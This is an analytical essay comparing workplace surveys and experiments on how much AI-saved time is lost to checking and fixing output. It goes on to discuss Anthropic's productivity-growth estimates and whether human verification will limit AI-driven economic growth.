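Workday (2026) announced that nearly 40% of the time AI saves is lost to fixing low-quality output, which its press release describes as correcting mistakes, rewriting content and double-checking output from generic tools. The method page of the full report, *Beyond Productivity*, describes something narrower.

In a November 2025 survey for Workday, the time people said they lost to low-quality AI output equalled 37% of the time they said AI saved them. Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 full-time workers, half of them leaders and half employees, at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. All used AI or had personal exposure to it at work. They estimated how much time AI saved them each week, and how much time they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting low-quality AI output "received from others". Workday took the midpoints of the ranges people chose,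 added up each set of answers, and divided the total time lost by the total time saved.

The 37% therefore measures the time lost to colleagues' AI output ("workslop", in BetterUp's term) and leaves out the time people spend checking their own. If respondents had already subtracted their own checking from the savings they reported, ten hours saved would leave 6.3 after they fixed other people's output. If they hadn't, the true figure would be lower, but how much lower can't be calculated from the survey.

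People also have to fix bad work that colleagues produce without AI. In BetterUp's survey, recipients thought AI was responsible for only about 17% of the time they spent on workslop. If the same share applied here, AI would account for about 6 of the 37 percentage points.

Workday also reports that only 14% of employees consistently achieve "net-positive outcomes" from AI. This is hard to reconcile with the 37% figure, which implies that people keep most of the time they save. Workday groups respondents by whether they save a lot of time and whether they spend a lot of time fixing output, so the 14% are probably those who save a lot and fix little. Many of the others may still save more time than they spend fixing output.

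Workday sells software for managing staff and finances, and Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI* promotes the company's own AI alongside the findings.

### Glean's 11 hours and 6.4 hours

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) reports both a larger saving and a larger loss. Its survey covered 6,000 full-time workers in the US, the UK and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. Workers said AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week, but they spent 6.4 hours making AI usable, which the report calls "botsitting". The sample leans towards senior staff, technology companies and people who use AI, although the researchers say the main findings hold after adjusting for this.

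Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* divides most of the 6.4 hours into 2.3 for giving the AI context, 2.2 for supervising its output and 1.7 for debugging. Only the supervising is strictly checking, because giving context is part of specifying the task and debugging is mostly repair.

Glean treats the 11 hours as a gross saving, which would leave 4.6 hours after botsitting. But the 11 hours may instead be the time the automated work would have taken by hand. Workers also said that AI automates 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. If the figure comes from there, the net saving is what remains after subtracting all the time people spend on that work with AI.

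Besides botsitting, workers spend about 6.2 hours a week producing work with AI. Subtracting both from 11 hours turns the saving into a loss of 1.6 hours, even without the 4.7 hours they spend learning tools and building agents. That is probably too pessimistic, because some of those hours presumably go into work that people didn't count as automated. Still, the same survey is compatible with a saving of 11 hours, a saving of 4.6 or a small loss. (The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Babysitting the Machine*, a podcast interview with Hinds, gives the saving as 13 hours.)

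Some botsitting is worthwhile. People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on it, compared with 33% for those who benefited least. The first group may get better results because they check more, or they may give AI harder work.

According to Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), the company sells a platform that connects AI to a firm's data and context. It therefore has a commercial interest in the report's conclusion that a lack of context is reducing the gains.

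### Foxit's 16 minutes

Foxit's *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026) reports the bleakest figures. Foxit makes PDF software with AI features, and argues that the solution is better integration and less validation work. Sapio Research surveyed 400 senior executives responsible for AI and 1,000 desk-based workers in the US and the UK for Foxit. The executives said AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and that they spent 4 hours 20 minutes validating its output, a net gain of 16 minutes. The other workers reported saving 3.6 hours and spending 3 hours 50 minutes on review, a net loss of 14 minutes. TechRadar's *How much time is AI really saving your workers* reported the 14-minute loss as a gain.

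These results are small differences between two large guesses. If executives overestimated their savings by just 6%, their gain disappears, and if the other workers underestimated theirs by 7%, their loss does. Whether people had already allowed for validation matters far more:

| Survey | Time saved a week | Time lost a week | Left if people had not allowed for checking | Left if they had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
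| Workday, for every 10 hours saved | 10 hours | 3.7 hours fixing others' output | Less than 6.3 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Glean | 11 hours | 6.4 hours | 4.6 hours | 11 hours |
| Foxit, executives | 4 h 36 min | 4 h 20 min | 16 minutes | 4 h 36 min |
| Foxit, other workers | 3 h 36 min | 3 h 50 min | −14 minutes | 3 h 36 min |

Respondents probably differed in how they understood the question. Someone who says that AI saves them four hours a week may well mean that they finish four hours earlier even after checking its work. If half of Foxit's executives had already subtracted validation time and half hadn't, the average net saving would be nearly two and a half hours a week. In the same survey, 79% of non-executives felt more productive, which would fit this reading, although people can feel more productive without being faster.

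### Why people misjudge the time they save

Better-worded survey questions would remove the double counting, but people would still have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, because they rarely do the same task both ways. They may also forget the minutes they spent rewording a prompt or correcting a mistake the next day, and they may never hear about the time a colleague lost.

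People may also have reasons to misreport how much AI helps them. In Glean's survey, 33% of workers said they exaggerate their AI skills and 33% said they downplay AI's help, so their answers could err in either direction. BCG (2026) found that 42% of frontline employees who regularly use AI say it saves them at least a workday a week. In the same survey, nearly half of respondents said they spend more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. It is hard to know how many of them accounted for that time when they estimated their savings.

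Such errors can reverse the result. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mistake on much simpler work. They ran three preregistered experiments, filing their plans before collecting the data, with 2,691 participants in total. The 24 tasks included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and summarising a short passage.

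In the main experiment, 600 people predicted, among other things, how long the tasks would take with and without AI. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page.

| Average seconds per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Saved by AI | 55.7 | 7.5 |

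The actual saving of 7.5 seconds is not clearly different from zero. People predicted well how long the task would take without AI, but expected the work with AI to take half as long as it did. Prompting alone took 48.7 seconds, more than they had predicted for the whole task, and reading and using the answer took another 37.6 seconds. They seem to have pictured the AI answering and forgotten the time they would spend writing the prompt and using the answer.

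AI made people 10 seconds slower on the easier version of each task, so it must have saved time on the harder versions, by roughly 25 seconds if people did equal numbers of each.

Using AI didn't correct the mistake. In another experiment, people who had to do two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. The group that started with AI was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. However, Yu and colleagues measured this immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show what people would learn over months.

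Part of the explanation may be that AI makes work feel easier, and people mistake the reduced effort for saved time. In the main experiment, people who used AI reported less effort even though they saved almost no time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a related preregistered study of 1,237 people, found the same combination.

These experiments can't be used to correct the workplace surveys, mainly because every task took less than five minutes by hand. A 49-second prompt takes about half as long as a 94-second task but less than 1% as long as a 90-minute brief. A brief needs a longer prompt and a longer check, but it also contains much more work that AI could remove. The participants also had little at stake, GPT-4o is now old, and the people who made the predictions had not just done the tasks, whereas survey respondents are looking back on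 their own work. The experiments support the general point that people overlook the time they spend operating AI, but they don't show how much to subtract from reported savings.

### What Anthropic adjusted

Estimates for the whole economy add up savings across thousands of tasks, so a small mistake about checking can greatly affect the total. Anthropic originally estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the next decade. To calculate this, Anthropic weighted Claude's estimates of the time saved on each task by that task's share of wages, then spread the total over ten years. It assumed that models already in use would be widely adopted and would not improve.

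In January 2026, Anthropic responded to the criticism that this estimate ignores reliability. It noted in its report that the benefits will be smaller if workers have to validate AI output, but the adjustment it made was for failed tasks. It multiplied the saving on each task by the share of conversations in which Claude judged that the task had succeeded. This reduced the estimate to 1.2 points based on use of the Claude app, and to 1.0 based on use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Neither figure includes a measurement of checking time.

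Multiplying by the success rate would be right if a job consisted of many small parts and workers used AI only for the parts it could do, which is how Anthropic justifies the method. But that assumes workers know in advance where AI will succeed. If they have to try it and check the result, they save less time than the method estimates.

Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand and 18 with AI, and AI succeeds two-thirds of the time. The table shows what the growth estimate would be if every task in the calculation were like this one. (The estimate adds up logarithms of the speedups, so it doesn't fall in proportion to the minutes.)

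| Assumption | Minutes per task with AI | Added growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI always succeeds and nobody checks | 18 | 1.8 points |
| Anthropic's adjustment for success | 31 | 1.2 points |
| People redo every failure by hand | 48 | 0.7 points |
| They also check every output for 15 minutes | 63 | 0.4 points |

The last two rows overstate the loss for people who repair a failed draft instead of starting again. They also use an invented checking time, because nobody has measured the real one across the economy. But they show that 1.0 to 1.2 points is not an estimate of growth after checking, and that even a fairly short check could remove much of the remaining growth.

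Anthropic also allowed for the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom. If workers can't easily substitute one task for another, the original estimate falls to 0.7–0.9 points, or 0.6–0.8 with the adjustment for success. If they can easily shift their time towards the work AI speeds up most, the original estimate rises to 2.2–2.6 points.

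### Whether human checking limits growth

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that checking will become the most important of these bottlenecks. As AI gets cheaper, firms can produce almost unlimited work, but people can check only so much of it, so the gap between what AI can do and what people can check widens. Firms will be tempted to use unchecked work because others bear part of the harm from errors. The supply of good checkers may also shrink, since junior staff no longer learn by doing the work and experts' corrections help train the AI that replaces them.

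The time needed for checking would limit growth. Suppose each report takes 60 minutes to write and 20 to check. If AI cuts the writing time to zero, a worker can produce four times as many reports, because each one takes 20 minutes instead of 80. After that, output per worker grows only as fast as checking speeds up, so if checking gets 2% faster each year, output also grows by 2% a year.

The fourfold gain weakens the more pessimistic versions of the argument. An economy that moved its writers into checking would become much richer before it reached the limit, provided the writers could check. People who have written such reports for years probably could, but their successors might not be able to, which is why the loss of junior training matters so much to the argument.

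Another objection is that the human time needed for checking isn't fixed. Rust's compiler and Bun's tests checked a million lines of code that no person could have read in 11 days, and a proof checker can do the same for mathematics. This objection is strong where a machine can recognise a correct result, but weaker for strategies and legal arguments, where AI reviewers make some of the same errors as the systems they check and have difficulty matching experts' judgement.

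Sampling is probably the strongest reply, because people don't have to check everything they rely on. A firm can check a sample of AI output, just as a manufacturer tests a few parts from each batch. An audit of 352 outputs takes the same time whether the system then produces a thousand more or a million. Checking then limits how many new kinds of work firms can safely hand over, but not how much of each kind they produce. Sampling works only if errors are rare, the work stays similar and no single error is disastrous.

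Catalini, Hui and Wu expect growth to continue if firms and governments expand the capacity to verify work along with the capacity to produce it. Their argument is most convincing for varied, high-stakes work that only experts can judge, and it is unclear how much of the economy consists of such work.

### Evidence from firms and national statistics

Chen and Stratton's evidence of a bottleneck in code review supports the argument as it applies to software. The company that He and colleagues followed got around the same bottleneck partly by checking less. The errors missed as a result show up later or are never noticed.

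Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the largest gains from AI come in structured work where outputs are easy to monitor. The studies it reviews put the gain at about 50% for marketing output, 26% for software development and 14% to 15% for customer support, with smaller gains on tasks that need deeper reasoning. This pattern is consistent with checking time reducing the gains, but it doesn't show that, because AI may also just be better at structured work.

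For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% said it had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. On average, the firms expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years. In Hinds and colleagues' survey, only 13% of workers said their organisation was performing significantly better because of AI.

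Light use of AI would explain these results even if checking had not cancelled the savings. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If their staff used it for as long and it saved them a third of that time, they would save half an hour, or about 1% of a 40-hour week, which few managers would notice even if nobody checked anything. Workers may also spend the time they save on better work, extra tasks of little value or longer breaks.

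National figures look more favourable. In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. He saw this as an early benefit of AI. The rise is about as large as Anthropic's estimates, but investment, changes in who is working and the business cycle also affect productivity, and statisticians often revise the figures.

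Even if economists could work out AI's total contribution to productivity, they couldn't use it to work out how much time people spend checking AI's work. Productivity statistics divide output by hours worked, and an hour of checking counts the same as an hour of drafting. Suppose AI helps with 10% of all working hours and cuts that time by 30%, but checking uses up a third of the time saved. The economy then saves 2% of its hours instead of 3%. If the saving builds up over three years, checking lowers annual productivity growth by about a third of a percentage point. AI that cut the time by only 20% and needed no checking would produce the same figures.

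Errors that checking misses also make the savings harder to measure. When a household pays a lawyer to undo an AI mistake, the fee adds to GDP. The loss from a bad investment based on a wrong figure may appear years later and in another industry.

Economists could get better evidence by comparing firms that had just made checking easier, through automated tests or linked sources, with firms that used the same AI but hadn't yet done so. If the first group's output rose faster without more errors reaching customers, the difference would show how much checking had limited output.
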